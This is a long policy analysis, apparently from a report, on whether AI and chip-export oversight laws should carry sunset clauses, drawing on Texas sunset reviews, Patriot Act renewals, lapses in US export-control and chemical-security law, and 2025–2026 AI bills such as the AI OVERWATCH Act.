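In *Money for Nothing* (1997), the economist Fred McChesney argued that politicians can profit from regulation without passing any. They threaten an industry with a costly law, collect contributions, and then drop the bill. A sunset clause creates a similar threat at regular intervals. Anyone who benefits from the law has to defend it before each deadline, and legislators could use that to seek contributions.

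The law professor Rebecca Kysar made a related case against temporary laws in *Lasting Legislation* (2011), drawing on American tax policy. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. The credit had broad support for most of that period, so the deadlines did little to test whether it should exist. But they gave companies a reason to lobby every year or two and made it harder for them to plan research.

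Repeated renewals also favour groups that can afford to lobby every time. Nvidia can keep lobbyists in Washington permanently, while a public-interest group may win one renewal and lack the money for the next. This objection is weaker for chips than for taxes. Chip makers and their opponents already fight over the annual defence bill, as they did over the GAIN AI Act, so a renewal every seven or ten years would add little lobbying. But it would raise the stakes, because chip makers could win simply by preventing a vote.

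### What American states achieved

State sunset laws abolished fewer agencies than their supporters had hoped. Richard Kearney's survey *Sunset* (1990) counted about a dozen states that had repealed or suspended their laws. Reviews took a lot of staff time, and the agencies that legislatures abolished were often so small that closing them saved little.

Texas has one of the longest-running sunset systems, dating from 1977. Its Sunset Advisory Commission consists of ten legislators and two members of the public, with a permanent professional staff. Most agencies come up for review every twelve years. By the commission's own count, the legislature had abolished roughly 90 agencies by the early 2020s. It closed about 40 of them outright and moved some or all of the others' work to different bodies. The commission had carried out more than 500 reviews by then, so fewer than one in ten ended in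 outright closure. One of the early agencies to be abolished was the Pink Bollworm Commission, which dealt with a cotton pest.

Reform has been much more common than abolition. The legislature has adopted about four-fifths of the commission's recommendations since 2001, again by the commission's count. Some address capture directly. The commission routinely recommends that agency boards include members of the public and exclude lobbyists and trade association officers. These changes are useful, but the number of adopted recommendations doesn't show that the agencies then regulated any better, and a recommendation that an industry has already weakened counts as much as any other.

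The review of the Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, shows how a sunset clause can fail where capture is most likely. Its three commissioners are elected and can take campaign money from the companies they regulate. Sunset staff recommended limiting their fundraising and renaming the agency so that voters would know what it does. The legislature failed to pass the commission's sunset bill in 2011 and 2013, and kept the agency going by other means. In 2017 it renewed the agency for twelve years without either change. The staff had identified the problem, but the industry had at least as much influence in the legislature as in the agency.

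Sunset reviews have very rarely ended occupational licensing, one of Stigler's examples of regulation that serves an industry. In *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (2015), Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in forty years of a state ending the licensing of an occupation. Licensed workers have far more reason to attend the hearings than their customers do.

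Not every abolition was a success either. Colorado stopped licensing funeral directors in the early 1980s after a sunset review. In 2023 investigators found about 190 decaying bodies at a funeral home there, and in 2024 the legislature voted to bring licensing back. Licensing might not have prevented the case, since the state's inspection powers were also weak, but the public had gone forty years without a safeguard that other states kept.

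The licensing record probably makes sunset clauses look safer for compute oversight than they would be. Barbers and plumbers generally want their licensing boards to survive, so the best-organised group at a renewal argues for keeping the board. With chip export controls, the best-organised group would include sellers who want fewer licence requirements. Their influence could end a useful control, just as the influence of licensed trades kept useless boards alive. The biggest developers might instead argue for keeping a licence for large training runs, since it could favour them.

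### The Patriot Act renewals

The Patriot Act is a closer parallel to compute oversight because it concerned national security and much of the evidence was secret. Congress passed it six weeks after the September 2001 attacks and set sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made fourteen of them permanent in March 2006 and extended the other two until the end of 2009. Those two covered secret orders for business records and wiretaps that follow a person from phone to phone.

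Congress used the 2006 renewal to obtain some changes that a count of expired powers would not show. Companies that received an order for business records gained an explicit right to consult a lawyer and challenge the order in court. Congress also told the Justice Department's inspector general to audit the FBI's use of business-records orders and of national security letters, which are demands for customer records that need no court approval. In 2007 the inspector general reported that the FBI had misused the letters and under-reported them to Congress. This was the most revealing review to come out of the renewal, although the power to issue the letters had never had an expiry date. Congress might not have ordered the audit without the deadline on the other powers.

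The later renewals were less encouraging. From 2006 the government used the business-records provision to collect the phone records of most Americans, under a secret, court-approved interpretation. Congress extended the provision in 2010 and 2011, and many members voted without knowing about the programme. Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, revealed it in 2013. When the provision came up for renewal again in 2015, Congress banned bulk collection. The deadline gave reformers leverage in all three years, but they could use it properly only once they knew what the government was doing.

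Chip controls would pose a similar difficulty. Because so much of the evidence is secret, legislators voting on a renewal might have only a summary from the agency and industry estimates to rely on.

### Sunset clauses in AI bills

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme at the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers could not release such a model without taking part, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The programme would end seven years after enactment "unless renewed by Congress".

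This is close to what Gersen had in mind. Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would have to use the test results to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, and would then update the recommendation every year. Congress would have several years of evidence before it had to decide. But the department would be reporting on its own programme, and the bill sets no criteria for renewal.

The bill's compute threshold is also much harder to change than it should be. The Energy Secretary can propose a new definition of the models covered, but Congress must approve it by joint resolution, which needs the same agreement as an ordinary law. Any one party able to block a law could therefore keep an obsolete threshold in place for seven years and then end the programme by blocking its renewal.

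The Senate bill also needs clearer terms for what happens after the sunset. It would end the programme without expressly ending the ban on releasing models outside it. A court would probably treat the ban as having no effect by then, but one more sentence in the bill could remove the doubt. The bill contains no instructions for the model weights and training data that the department would hold when the programme closed. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that a year later Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill.

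The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan sets a much shorter term. Its duties to publish safety plans and report incidents "shall cease to have effect 3 years after the date of enactment" unless Congress reauthorises them. The same date applies to the audit system, the Commerce Department centre that would run it, and the ban on state laws about model development. Only some provisions, notably the whistleblower protections, are exempt from the sunset.

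The three-year term would give Congress only about four rounds of audits to consider before it voted on renewal. Large developers would have up to a year to publish their plans and hire a licensed auditor, and audits would then follow every six months. From January 2028, the centre's director would also send Congress an annual assessment, with proposals for new definitions and powers. But the director's own office would close if Congress let the law expire, so the director would be unlikely to report that its work was unnecessary.

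The draft does handle the reversion point well. If the federal duties ended, the ban on state laws would end on the same day, and California and New York could presumably enforce their own AI laws again. Developers would then face several sets of state rules, so those that prefer a single national standard would have a reason to support renewal. This partly corrects the imbalance described above. A safety group still complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

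Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill in July. The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) warned that the bill did not tie its override of state laws to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the duties, the override would remain, and companies would be free of both the state laws and the federal duties. Sponsors who want the protection of the June arrangement would need to link the two provisions explicitly.

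By December the leading proposals had become more ambitious. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so those laws would remain in force if the federal regulator closed. Export control has no equivalent protection, because states cannot license chip exports to China.

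### A sunset for a compute licensing body

A longer term makes a needed control less likely to lapse. Suppose a control the public still needs has a 90 percent chance of passing each renewal. With a three-year term, it comes up for renewal four times in thirteen years, and its chance of passing all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. With a seven-year term, it comes up only once, so its chance is 90 percent. A longer term also gives companies more certainty and officials more time to learn the work.

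A short term may not even produce much evidence. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, another of the three December proposals, would start only after 18 months, so under a three-year sunset they would be in force for half the term. A sunrise clause, Frazier's idea, would help by delaying a law until the regulator had shown that it had the staff and systems to enforce it. Congress could then count the term from that day, so a slow start would not shorten the trial period.

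But seven years is far too long to leave a compute threshold without review. A threshold set in 2019 would predate ChatGPT by three years. Because the rules need frequent review and the body that makes them needs a fairly long life, a single sunset date can't serve both.

A law can require reviews without tying them to an expiry date. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July bill, would do this by requiring the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether the licensed auditors were independent of the AI industry. It is unclear whether legislators and officials act on a report when no deadline forces them to. Frazier cites mixed evidence. Nine federal agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006, and very few changes followed. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that they had revised, clarified or removed text 90 percent of the time.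 Frazier attributes the difference to how seriously each administration took the task. Another possible explanation is that agencies in the later study mostly reviewed rules they already meant to change.

A compulsory vote would be a reasonable compromise. An outside reviewer would publish recommendations every two years or so, and both chambers of Congress would have to vote on them by a fixed date. If Congress rejected the recommendations or missed the date, the existing law would stay in force. Defenders of the controls could still block changes, so this would do less against entrenchment than a true sunset. But it would make legislators address the subject, and a chip maker could not end the controls just by delaying a bill.

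Neither the licensing agency nor the industry should conduct the review. Frazier suggests that university centres for AI law could evaluate legislation. They could do this well for published safety plans, but they would need access to secret evidence to assess chip licensing. The Government Accountability Office or an inspector general could get that access, although either would need staff who understand chips. Texas has the advantage of permanent review staff, who have reviewed many agencies and don't depend on any one of them for their jobs.

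How much of the law should expire depends on how much harm a lapse would do. A reporting requirement for training runs could have a true sunset of about seven years, since a lapse would do little lasting damage. Export licensing should not expire on the same terms, because buyers could stock up on chips during a gap. If Congress wants an end date there, it could let the power to add new controls expire but keep existing licence requirements in force and allow BIS to update or relax them. BIS would then have to return to Congress for wider powers.

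## What happens when an oversight law expires

Before 2018, every general peacetime law that Congress passed to control exports of civilian goods with military uses, including computers, had an end date. From the 1970s, Congress often let these laws expire, and each time presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls going. When the law on security at chemical plants expired in 2023, no such power was available, and inspections stopped.

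### Twenty-three years on emergency powers

Congress passed the Export Control Act in 1949 and renewed it seven times by 1965 with few changes, as Fergusson, Shuey and colleagues recount in *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization* (2003). Its successor lapsed in 1976, and President Ford continued the controls under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. Congress then passed the Export Administration Act of 1979, which lapsed several times in the 1980s and early 1990s before expiring in August 1994. Congress revived it in November 2000, but it expired again on 20 August 2001 and Congress did not revive it again. For about 23 of the 24 years from August 1994 to August 2018, BIS and its predecessor worked without the statute behind their regulations.

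Presidents relied instead on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreign countries and their nationals after declaring a national emergency. When the 1979 Act lapsed in September 1990, President George H. W. Bush declared its expiry an "unusual and extraordinary threat". Bill Clinton made a similar declaration in August 1994, as did George W. Bush in August 2001, three days before the Act ran out. Their orders kept the existing regulations in force, so exporters still needed the same licences. BIS reviewed 21,213 applications in the 2008 budget year, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The Export Administration Act*. The agency could also change its rules, and it rewrote most of them in 1996.

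Congress came close to passing a new law more than once. The House approved a bill in 1996, but the Senate didn't take it up. In 1999 the Senate Banking Committee approved another by 20 votes to none. The chairmen of four other committees then blocked it, according to Fergusson's *The Export Administration Act* (2003), which describes a lasting dispute between members who wanted more exports and members who worried about national security. The Senate passed a similar bill by 85 to 14 in September 2001, but House committees amended it in ways the administration opposed, and it never became law. The emergency powers probably made compromise less urgent, because a senator could stop a bill without ending export controls.

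### What was missing

William Reinsch, who ran the export bureau, described the drawbacks to a Senate subcommittee in January 1999. Penalties were the clearest.

| | 1979 Act | Emergency powers in 2003 | Emergency powers from October 2007 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | $10,000, or $100,000 for national security controls | $10,000 | $250,000, or twice the value of the transaction | $300,000, or twice the value of the transaction |
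| Criminal fine | $250,000 for individuals; $1 million or five times the value of the exports for firms | $50,000 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Prison | 10 years | 10 years | 20 years | 20 years |

If a firm deliberately and illegally shipped computers worth $40 million, the 1979 Act allowed a criminal fine of up to $200 million, while the emergency statute allowed $50,000, or about an eighth of one percent of the sale. The government could still seek prison sentences and bar the firm from exporting. Congress fixed the weak fines in 2007 by raising the penalties in the emergency statute, but left the export law expired.

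The bureau's enforcement agents also lost their police powers. Each had to become a special deputy US marshal to carry guns, make arrests or execute search warrants, which was workable but took up staff time. American diplomats were also in an awkward position, urging Russia, Ukraine and China to adopt stronger export control laws while the United States had no such law in force.

The legal challenges had less effect than officials feared. The 1979 Act kept licence applications confidential, but the emergency statute had no explicit confidentiality provision. A Florida newspaper publisher and the Wisconsin Project, a research group on weapons proliferation, both sued for licensing records, and appeals courts ruled for the Commerce Department in 2001 and 2003. An earlier challenge to the controls themselves had also failed in 1982, when an appeals court upheld the convictions of Spawr Optical,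 a maker of laser mirrors, over exports during the 1976 lapse.

Someone worried about capture might have wanted the department to lose the records cases, because the files could have shown whether officials favoured particular sellers. The 1979 Act had limited court review of licensing decisions, but the emergency statute gave the president no power to do so. The lapse therefore weakened enforcement but made it slightly easier for outsiders to check on the agency.

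Most of the evidence of harm comes from officials who were asking Congress for a new law and had reason to stress the problems. Even so, Reinsch told the senators he did not want to overstate them, and the officials offered no figures showing that illegal exports had risen.

### Renewal by the president

A national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, so export controls still had a kind of sunset clause during the lapses. Under the 1979 Act, the controls would end unless both chambers and the president agreed to extend them. During a lapse, the president could use emergency powers to keep them in force alone, and Congress could end them against the president's wishes only if two-thirds of both chambers voted to override a veto.

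In the National Emergencies Act of 1976, Congress originally kept the power to end an emergency by a vote of both chambers, without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not use legislative vetoes of this kind, and since 1985 ending an emergency has required a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

The wider record of emergencies suggests that annual renewal by a president is a weak check. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. More than 40 emergencies were in force by the mid-2020s. The 1976 law requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency, but Congress has mostly ignored this duty. In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. Congress did end the pandemic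 emergency in 2023, but President Biden had already planned to end it a month later.

Presidents sometimes end emergencies voluntarily. George W. Bush ended the 1994 export emergency in April 2001, five months after Congress had revived the Act. His *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Final Report on the National Emergency* accompanied the closing report. The emergency he declared that August has lasted much longer. Presidents kept renewing it even after Congress passed a permanent export law in 2018, partly because some sanctions on weapons proliferation still depended on it.

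The controls therefore continued after the Act expired, under a power that Congress supervised less. The change was smaller in practice than on paper, because the executive orders directed officials to follow the expired Act as far as the law allowed, and Congress could still legislate on particular exports. In 1997 it required advance notice of some computer sales, and in 1998 it moved satellite licensing from Commerce to the State Department. But Congress intervened only occasionally, and regular reporting under the expired Act depended on the executive's cooperation.

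### The permanent law of 2018

Congress passed the permanent Export Control Reform Act in August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act restored the agents' police powers, let them run undercover operations and set its own penalties. A transition clause, now in the U.S. Code, kept existing regulations and licences in force, so exporters did not have to apply again.

The 2018 Act also dropped some of the supervision required by the 1979 Act. Under the earlier law, foreign policy controls expired after a year unless the administration extended them and explained to Congress what they would achieve, and the Commerce Secretary had to testify about them at least once a year. The 2018 Act contains neither requirement, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) points out, although it does require an annual written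 report. Congress could have made the law permanent and still kept the yearly review of individual controls.

The 2018 Act has no expiry date, which has so far been useful for controlling chips. With a seven-year sunset, it would have expired in August 2025, shortly after the administration reversed its ban on sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. Every president who faced a lapse between 1976 and 2018 wanted to keep the controls. A president who did not want them could let most of the licensing system end by not declaring an emergency, and no one would have to defend its repeal. Under the 2018 Act, such a president can still loosen the rules, but has to issue new ones and take responsibility for them.

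### Lapses with nothing to fall back on

The Department of Homeland Security began its Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2007. The programme required plants with dangerous chemicals to report what they held, and those at high risk to adopt security plans. It covered about 3,200 high-risk sites when its legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, and the chemical industry supported renewal. But Senator Rand Paul objected to passing the bill without a full debate, and the Senate left for its summer recess without renewing the programme.

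The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which ran the programme, could no longer inspect plants, require them to report their chemicals or check their staff against the government's terrorist watchlist. It had been inspecting about 160 plants a month, finding at least one security gap in more than a third of inspections, and had been receiving about 9,000 new names a month to check. At those rates, two years without the programme meant roughly 3,800 missed inspections and more than 200,000 unchecked names. Many plants may have kept their guards and fences, but the government had lost its main way of checking. The agency could offer only voluntary help, and Congress had not restored the programme more than two years after the lapse.

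The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share information about cyberattacks with the government or each other. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, just as the government shut down for lack of funding. The protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Both times, Congress restored them for a few months. In September it put the next extension in another temporary funding bill, as DiMolfetta reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

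At the start of December 2026, the information sharing law was due to expire on the 11th. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Thirty-five business groups and senior administration officials wanted a long renewal. Paul, who by then chaired the Senate committee responsible, wouldn't support one unless it also restricted government pressure on social media companies.

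The lapses seem to have done only modest damage. In *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026), Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share cyber threat information, said he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from taking part. Companies already sharing information had established relationships and could expect Congress to restore their protection. His comments cover the whole period without a long-term renewal, not just the six weeks when the protections were gone.

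Both laws lapsed despite wide support, including from the companies they affected. A sunset clause can give bargaining power to a single opposing senator, because the Senate rarely has time for a full debate on a minor bill. A chip licensing law could not count on the same support from industry.

### If a compute law lapsed

If the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lapsed, chip export licensing would probably continue under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, provided the president wanted it to. The regulations already exist, and the emergency statute covers sales to foreign buyers. Its penalties are now close to those in the 2018 Act. Bureau of Industry and Security agents would probably lose some of their police powers again, and sellers would have new grounds for lawsuits.

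If the president let the controls lapse for six weeks, a buyer who obtained 40,000 H100 chips in that time could complete about 18 training runs of 10^26 operations over the next five years, and restoring the licence requirement would not prevent any of them.

Domestic datacenter inspection would be more like the chemical programme. The emergency statute applies to property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest, so it would be hard to use on an American company's datacenter serving American customers. A president might try the Defense Production Act, which Biden used for his 2023 reporting requirement, but most of that law also expires unless Congress renews it. If the inspection law expired, inspectors would probably have to leave. Once Congress restored their power, they could reconstruct some of what they had missed if operators had kept their records.

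Drafters could reduce the harm by including an automatic extension, which keeps a law in force for a short time when Congress misses the deadline. American education law extends many programmes for a year in this way. A 90-day extension would have covered both gaps in the cybersecurity law. It would not have saved the chemical programme, because an opponent prepared to hold out for years can wait another three months. Drafters could also avoid setting the expiry date on 30 September, when government funding runs out and Congress is least able to deal with anything else.

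A savings clause keeps existing licences and duties in effect. The 1979 Act had one for licences issued under earlier laws (U.S. Code, 2011), and the transition clause of 2018 served the same purpose. Both applied when a new statute replaced an old one, so a compute law would need a clause written specifically for expiry. That clause should preserve the ban on unlicensed exports as well as the licences, because an export licence is pointless without the ban. It should also preserve the conditions on chips already sold, such as a buyer's duty to screen remote users. For datacenters, it should preserve both the operator's permit and the inspector's right to enter.

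When three surveillance powers lapsed in March 2020, a savings clause let the government keep using them in investigations it had already begun. A general federal statute also preserves penalties for violations committed before a temporary law expires, unless that law provides otherwise.

Congress can repair some lapses afterwards. One bill on cybersecurity information would have made the legal protections retroactive to the day they expired. Congress can restore protection from lawsuits this way, but it cannot retroactively criminalise chip exports made while no licence was required.

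If only the power to add new controls expired, while existing licence requirements stayed in force, BIS could not close gaps in those requirements. Had it lost that power in early 2026, it could not have issued the November rule on datacenters that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Sellers would have had time to look for similar gaps, and any senator willing to block a renewal could have kept them open. At a minimum, BIS would need to keep the power to stop firms from evading existing controls.

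Congress should also decide in advance whether a president may use emergency powers to replace an expired compute law. It could allow this once, for six months, and require the president to report to Congress on every licence granted in that time. The controls would then survive a missed deadline, but a president could not run them for another 23 years without Congress's consent.

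## Time limits on individual controls, licences and permits

Congress can also make a law and its agency permanent but let individual decisions expire. Under the permanent 2018 export control act, BIS has set expiry dates for controls, licences and the suspension of one of its own rules. When one of these dates passes, the agency keeps its staff and powers, so officials can correct a mistake much faster than Congress can revive an expired statute.

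Missing an expiry date can loosen or tighten oversight, depending on what expires. When a control expires, oversight loosens because exporters can ship without asking permission. Oversight tightens when a licence expires, because exporters have to stop shipping, or when the suspension of a control expires, because the control comes back.

### Controls that expire

The United States usually adds a civilian technology with military uses to its control list after agreeing on it with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate export controls. Agreement can take years. In April 2012 BIS created a faster route, the 0Y521 category, for items that give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or raise foreign policy concerns. BIS can list such an item on its own authority, and exporters then generally need a licence for every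 country except Canada.

A listing lasts one year. BIS may extend it twice, for a year each time, provided the US government has proposed a shared control to the relevant international group. After that, the listing can continue only if the Under Secretary who heads BIS determines that it serves national security or foreign policy. If BIS neither extends the listing nor moves the item to a permanent entry, the item falls into EAR99, a residual class of items that exporters can send to most buyers without a licence.

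The condition on extensions is the best part of the design. A control that only one country applies may just send buyers to foreign sellers, so after a year the government must show that it has at least asked other countries to adopt it too.

The best-known case concerns software for training neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images. BIS listed it on 6 January 2020, covering only programs with a particular set of features. The Wassenaar members cancelled their December 2020 plenary because of the pandemic, and BIS extended the listing in January 2021 and again a year later. It had then used both ordinary extensions without obtaining a control shared by the other members, and only the Under Secretary could extend the listing further. Meanwhile, foreign developers could build similar tools from published open-source software, which the export rules don't cover. BIS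 has used the category only a handful of times, too few to show how often a temporary control leads to a lasting one.

In October 2022 BIS created new permanent entries for AI chips instead of using 0Y521, although the United States was acting alone. Under 0Y521, the first term would have ended in October 2023 and the last ordinary extension in October 2025, two months before the administration announced that it would allow H200 sales to China. Keeping any control after that would have required a formal finding by the head of BIS. International agreement on the control was also not possible in practice, because Wassenaar decisions need consensus and Russia is a member.

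An expiring control suits a new technology whose importance is uncertain and which other countries can also supply, such as a novel type of chip design software. It is a poor fit for leading AI chips, because officials already know these are important and, if they missed the renewal date, could not recall chips exported after the control lapsed.

### Licences and annual approvals

An ordinary BIS licence is valid for four years and covers a stated quantity of a stated item for a named buyer. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke it at any time without notice. The expiry date limits when the seller may ship, but has little effect on chips already delivered. If a licence covers 40,000 chips and the seller delivers them all in the first month, the remaining 47 months give BIS no further control over them. Licence conditions, such as a duty to screen remote users, may last longer, but BIS then has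 to enforce them against a buyer in another country.

Expiry works better where the buyer needs repeated deliveries, as a chip factory does. In October 2022 BIS restricted the sale of manufacturing equipment to advanced chip plants in China, and it gave the Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix a one-year exemption for their plants there. A year later it made the exemption open-ended by naming both companies "validated end-users", which could receive most equipment without individual licences. In August 2025 BIS announced that this status would end on 31 December. It said it would license what the plants needed to keep running but not equipment to expand or upgrade them.

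BIS expected the change to add about 1,000 licence applications a year, ten times its estimate for the H200 rule. In late December 2025 the US government instead gave each company a single approval covering its equipment for 2026. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC received similar treatment for its Nanjing plant. A yearly approval avoids most of the paperwork of individual licences, and it lets officials review all the equipment planned for a plant together and remove anything that would upgrade the plant.

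The annual approvals also mean that deliveries stop unless Washington renews them. Under the open-ended arrangement, Washington could stop deliveries only by revoking a permission, and it would have had to defend that decision to an ally. A plant can run for a while on the machines and spare parts it already has, so a refusal to renew would take effect gradually and both governments would have time to correct a mistake.

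This flexibility makes planning harder for Samsung and SK hynix. Their Chinese plants make a large share of their memory chips, and chip makers may order the most complex machines more than a year ahead, which is longer than the approval lasts. The companies may respond by investing elsewhere, which the US government might welcome. But a government that can close a company's factory every December may be tempted to demand concessions unrelated to chips, such as on tariffs or investment.

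Annual renewal may also encourage capture. A yearly decision on an entire plant raises what Laffont and Tirole call the stakes of collusion, and it repeatedly brings the same company and officials together. BIS already intends to allow maintenance and spare parts, so it could reduce both risks by approving these for three years at a time and reserving annual review for new machines.

### The suspended affiliates rule

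The Entity List names foreign organisations that cannot receive American technology without a licence. Until September 2025 a listed company could often keep buying through a subsidiary with a different name. BIS listed Inspur, a Chinese maker of AI servers, in March 2023, but did not add several of its subsidiaries until two years later. On 30 September 2025 BIS published the affiliates rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed entities. The rule adds their stakes together, so it would cover a company in which two listed companies each owned 30 percent.

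China announced wide new controls on rare earth exports nine days later. After Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce at the end of October, BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year, until 9 November 2026, and China suspended its rare earth measures.

On 5 November 2026, four days before the affiliates rule was due to return, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a notice extending the rule's one-year suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027. The notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), gives no reason for the new date. BIS had received public comments on the rule but did not consider them for the extension, leaving them for a future rulemaking.

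The reason was almost certainly diplomatic. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presented the extension as part of the truce. China had barred exports of sensitive goods to 16 American organisations in April 2025 and later suspended the ban. On 9 November its commerce ministry also extended that suspension by two months, to carry out what the two sides had agreed in trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

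The expiry date therefore worked as a deadline for negotiators, not as an occasion to review the rule. BIS could have spent the year finding out how many listed companies were buying chips through subsidiaries and how much it would cost exporters to check who owns their customers, but the notice contains nothing on either question.

A dated suspension still has an advantage over repeal. If the truce collapses, the affiliates rule returns without BIS having to draft anything, and Beijing knows this. But BIS can extend the suspension again with a short notice and no consultation. Repeated extensions would amount to repeal without an explanation, much as Commerce's press release did for the diffusion rule. Exporters worry instead that the rule will return in January, so they need to be able to trace their customers' owners. In November they had four days' notice that it wouldn't return then.

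Congress could limit this by capping the total length of any suspension, perhaps at two years. After that, BIS would have to enforce the rule or publish its reasons for withdrawing it. The cap would weaken the president's bargaining position in some negotiations, since China would know the concession couldn't last. It would also keep temporary concessions from quietly becoming permanent policy.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

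Congress is close to setting its own time limit. On 30 April 2026, Republican Senator Jim Banks introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) with Democrat Elizabeth Warren and four other senators. It would control the sale of datacenter chips to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and other arms-embargoed countries the Secretary of State designates. Its main limits are based on the chips' total processing performance (TPP).

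| Datacenter chip | Treatment under the April bill |
|---|---|
| TPP of 21,000 or more | BIS refuses every licence |
| TPP of 4,800 or more, first marketed after 1 January 2026 | BIS refuses every licence |
| Older chip with a TPP from 4,800 to just under 21,000 | BIS may grant a licence after notifying Congress |

The bill's ban also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is 21 or more. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with a TPP of about 15,800 and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. It is just below both limits. Nvidia's Blackwell B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is far above them.

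The low limit for new chips would stop Nvidia from designing products to fit just under the ban, as it did with the H20 under earlier rules. Oddly, it would also ban a chip launched in 2027 with a third of the H200's score, while the H200 itself could still be sold under licence.

The ban on the most capable chips has no end date in the April text. Several other provisions depend on an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" that the Commerce Secretary would send to Congress:

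- Existing licences for any covered chip would end as soon as the bill became law.
- BIS would then refuse every new application within one business day, until 14 days after Congress received the strategy.
- BIS could not change the bill's thresholds until 24 months after Congress received it. Any change would then need a majority vote of an interagency committee, an updated strategy and 30 days' consultation with Congress.

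The bill sets no deadline for the strategy. A Commerce Secretary who wanted to sell chips would have a reason to finish it within weeks, but one who opposed sales could withhold it indefinitely. That would keep the "temporary" refusal in force and delay any revision of the thresholds. Drafters who make a time limit depend on an official's report should also set a due date for the report, so that the official can't decide how long the measure lasts.

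The strategy could still be useful, because it would have to assess whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own chips if it could buy American ones. That is the main factual question behind David Sacks's case for selling. But the department that grants the licences would lead the work, and the Director of National Intelligence would only coordinate.

Once licensing resumed, BIS would have to send two congressional committees each application 30 days before approving it, or 60 days if it arrived between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress is often in recess. BIS would certify that the buyer does not support China's military or intelligence services, that American supply would not suffer and that the United States would keep its lead in total computing power. The April bill gives the committees time to object but no special power to stop a licence. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants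 veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* described an earlier version as giving Congress a veto.

Another part of the bill would loosen controls. American companies that met security and ownership standards could send covered chips to their own datacenters in most countries without a licence, if they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States. That exemption has no end date either, although companies would have to pass an audit or attest to their compliance every year.

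Supporters argued that American buyers should come first while chips are scarce. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a Washington think tank, also quoted an Alibaba researcher who said the American advantage in compute might be "one to two orders of magnitude". This supports the view that the controls have had an effect, but it doesn't show how long they should last.

The ban became temporary in July, when Banks got a version of the bill into the Senate's annual defence bill. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reports that the version would affirm the president's existing ban on the most advanced chips and extend it for 18 months. This version kept the certifications to Congress, the bar on blanket approvals and the strategy. *Tech* (2026), a news item that Banks's office reposted, reported that negotiators had shortened the ban from two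 years. The April text contains no two-year ban, so the figure may come from an intermediate draft or confusion with the 24-month freeze on thresholds.

The bill had still not become law in early December 2026. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Drawing partly on Bloomberg, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that leaders expected to release the full defence bill within days. According to Faisal, the ban would last "at least 18 months", Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and the bill would restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. Agreement among leaders does not guarantee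 passage. The Senate passed its previous defence bill by 77 votes to 20 (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025), but Congress still dropped the GAIN AI Act from the final version.

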